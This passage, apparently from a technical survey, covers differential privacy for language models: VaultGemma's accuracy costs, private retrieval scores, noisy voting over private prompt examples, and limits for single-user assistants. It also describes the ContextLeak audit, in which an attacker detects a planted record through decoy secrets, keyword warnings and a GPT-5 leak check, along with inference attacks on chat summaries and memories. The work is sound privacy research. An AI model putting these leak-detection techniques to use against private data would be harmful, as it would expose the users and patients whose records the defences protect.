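Sinha and colleagues found that VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older training data and methods of Gemma 2. The large drop on trivia makes sense, however, because the training method treats a fact that appears in few documents much like a private detail. VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its training data, so the model can still reveal a password that an operator puts in the system prompt.

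### Private retrieval and private examples

Differential privacy can also be applied when the model answers. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies it to the similarity scores that a search uses to compare a question with stored passages. In one set of tests, Gemma 3 12B answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval. With private scores at ε = 1, it answered 39.4 percent correctly, below the baseline of 46.4 percent, so retrieval lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered to 52.3 percent only at ε = 100, which allows an output to become about 10⁴³ times more likely and so gives no useful privacy guarantee. Protecting the scores also doesn't by itself protect a passage's text once the search has put it in the context.

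Other methods protect worked examples in the prompt. A clinic might show a model past patient notes with the correct diagnoses so that it can classify new ones. Choi and colleagues describe a method that splits the notes into separate groups and has the model answer once with each group. The software counts the answers as votes, adds noise to the counts and returns the answer with the highest noisy count. One patient's note can change only one vote, and the noise can hide that change.

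Free-text answers can't be counted as votes, so a related method turns them into embeddings, averages the embeddings and adds noise. The model also writes a set of candidate answers without seeing any private notes, and the method returns the candidate closest to the noisy average. This prevents the reply from quoting a note, but also limits it to what the model would have written without the notes.

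Both methods performed worse than ordinary prompting, even when Choi and colleagues removed all the noise. Each answer draws on only some of the examples, and the second method can choose only from text written without the examples. As they relaxed privacy, classification accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while free text barely improved.

### Auditing the promise

A coding mistake can break a defence's mathematical guarantee, and many defences have no guarantee. Choi and colleagues built ContextLeak to measure leaks from defences with or without one. They flip a coin to decide whether to add an artificial record, such as one containing a random string, to the private examples. They then ask the model a question designed to make its output depend on that record, and guess from the output whether the record was there. After many rounds, 50 percent correct guesses means the audit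 found no leak, and 100 percent means the record's presence was fully exposed.

The guesses also give a minimum for the true ε. Let TPR be the share of rounds with the record in which the auditor detects it, and FPR the share of rounds without it in which he wrongly reports it. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least the larger of

log(TPR / FPR) and log((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))

If he detects the record 60 percent of the time and raises false alarms 10 percent of the time, the first expression gives log 6, or about 1.8. With enough rounds to rule out luck, this result would disprove a claim that ε is 1. A low result proves much less because a different question might reveal more.

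Choi and colleagues found that leaks from the differentially private methods grew as ε increased. They also audited three defences that offer no privacy guarantee: decoy secrets, warnings about important keywords, and a check by GPT-5 that replaced any leaking reply. The GPT-5 check stopped a plain request for the private data, but their attack detected the private record through all three defences on every model they tried. The attack only needed the answer to change when the record was present, so the reply didn't have to contain anything that looked private.

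The audit gives the attacker unusual advantages. He chooses the record, knows its contents and only has to detect its presence, which is much easier than recovering an unknown patient's diagnosis. For the differentially private methods, he also sees the output immediately after the noisy combination step. The results therefore measure the worst case, not what an ordinary customer would learn.

### Many people or one user

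Differential privacy works best when an answer depends on many people and hardly at all on any one of them. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients have diabetes. One patient can change the count by at most one, so at ε = 1 the hospital can add a random error that averages about one patient, which leaves the published figure almost exact.

Summaries of many users' chats, such as those Anthropic's Clio produces, are a similar case. In CLIOPATRA, the attacker learned about a user because one extra chat made a summary appear. A differentially private summarization system would have to make that summary almost as likely to appear without the extra chat.

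A personal assistant has only one user, and a useful answer often depends entirely on that user's file. Suppose a caterer asks whether the user is allergic to nuts. Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the assistant can be at most 2.718 times as likely to say "yes" if the user is allergic as if he isn't, and the same limit applies to "no". An assistant that is equally reliable in both cases can therefore be right at most 73 percent of the time, which is too unreliable for a question about allergies. Raising ε to 5 would allow 99.3 percent accuracy, but the answer would then reveal the allergy almost as surely as the file does.

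Protecting each memory separately is weaker than protecting the whole file, because the facts in a file overlap. In the InferPriv experiments, three records pointed to each sensitive attribute. If each record had a budget of ε = 1, the three together would have a budget of 3, and a single reply could raise an attacker's suspicion from 1 percent to as much as 16.9 percent. Every further reply would add to the total budget.
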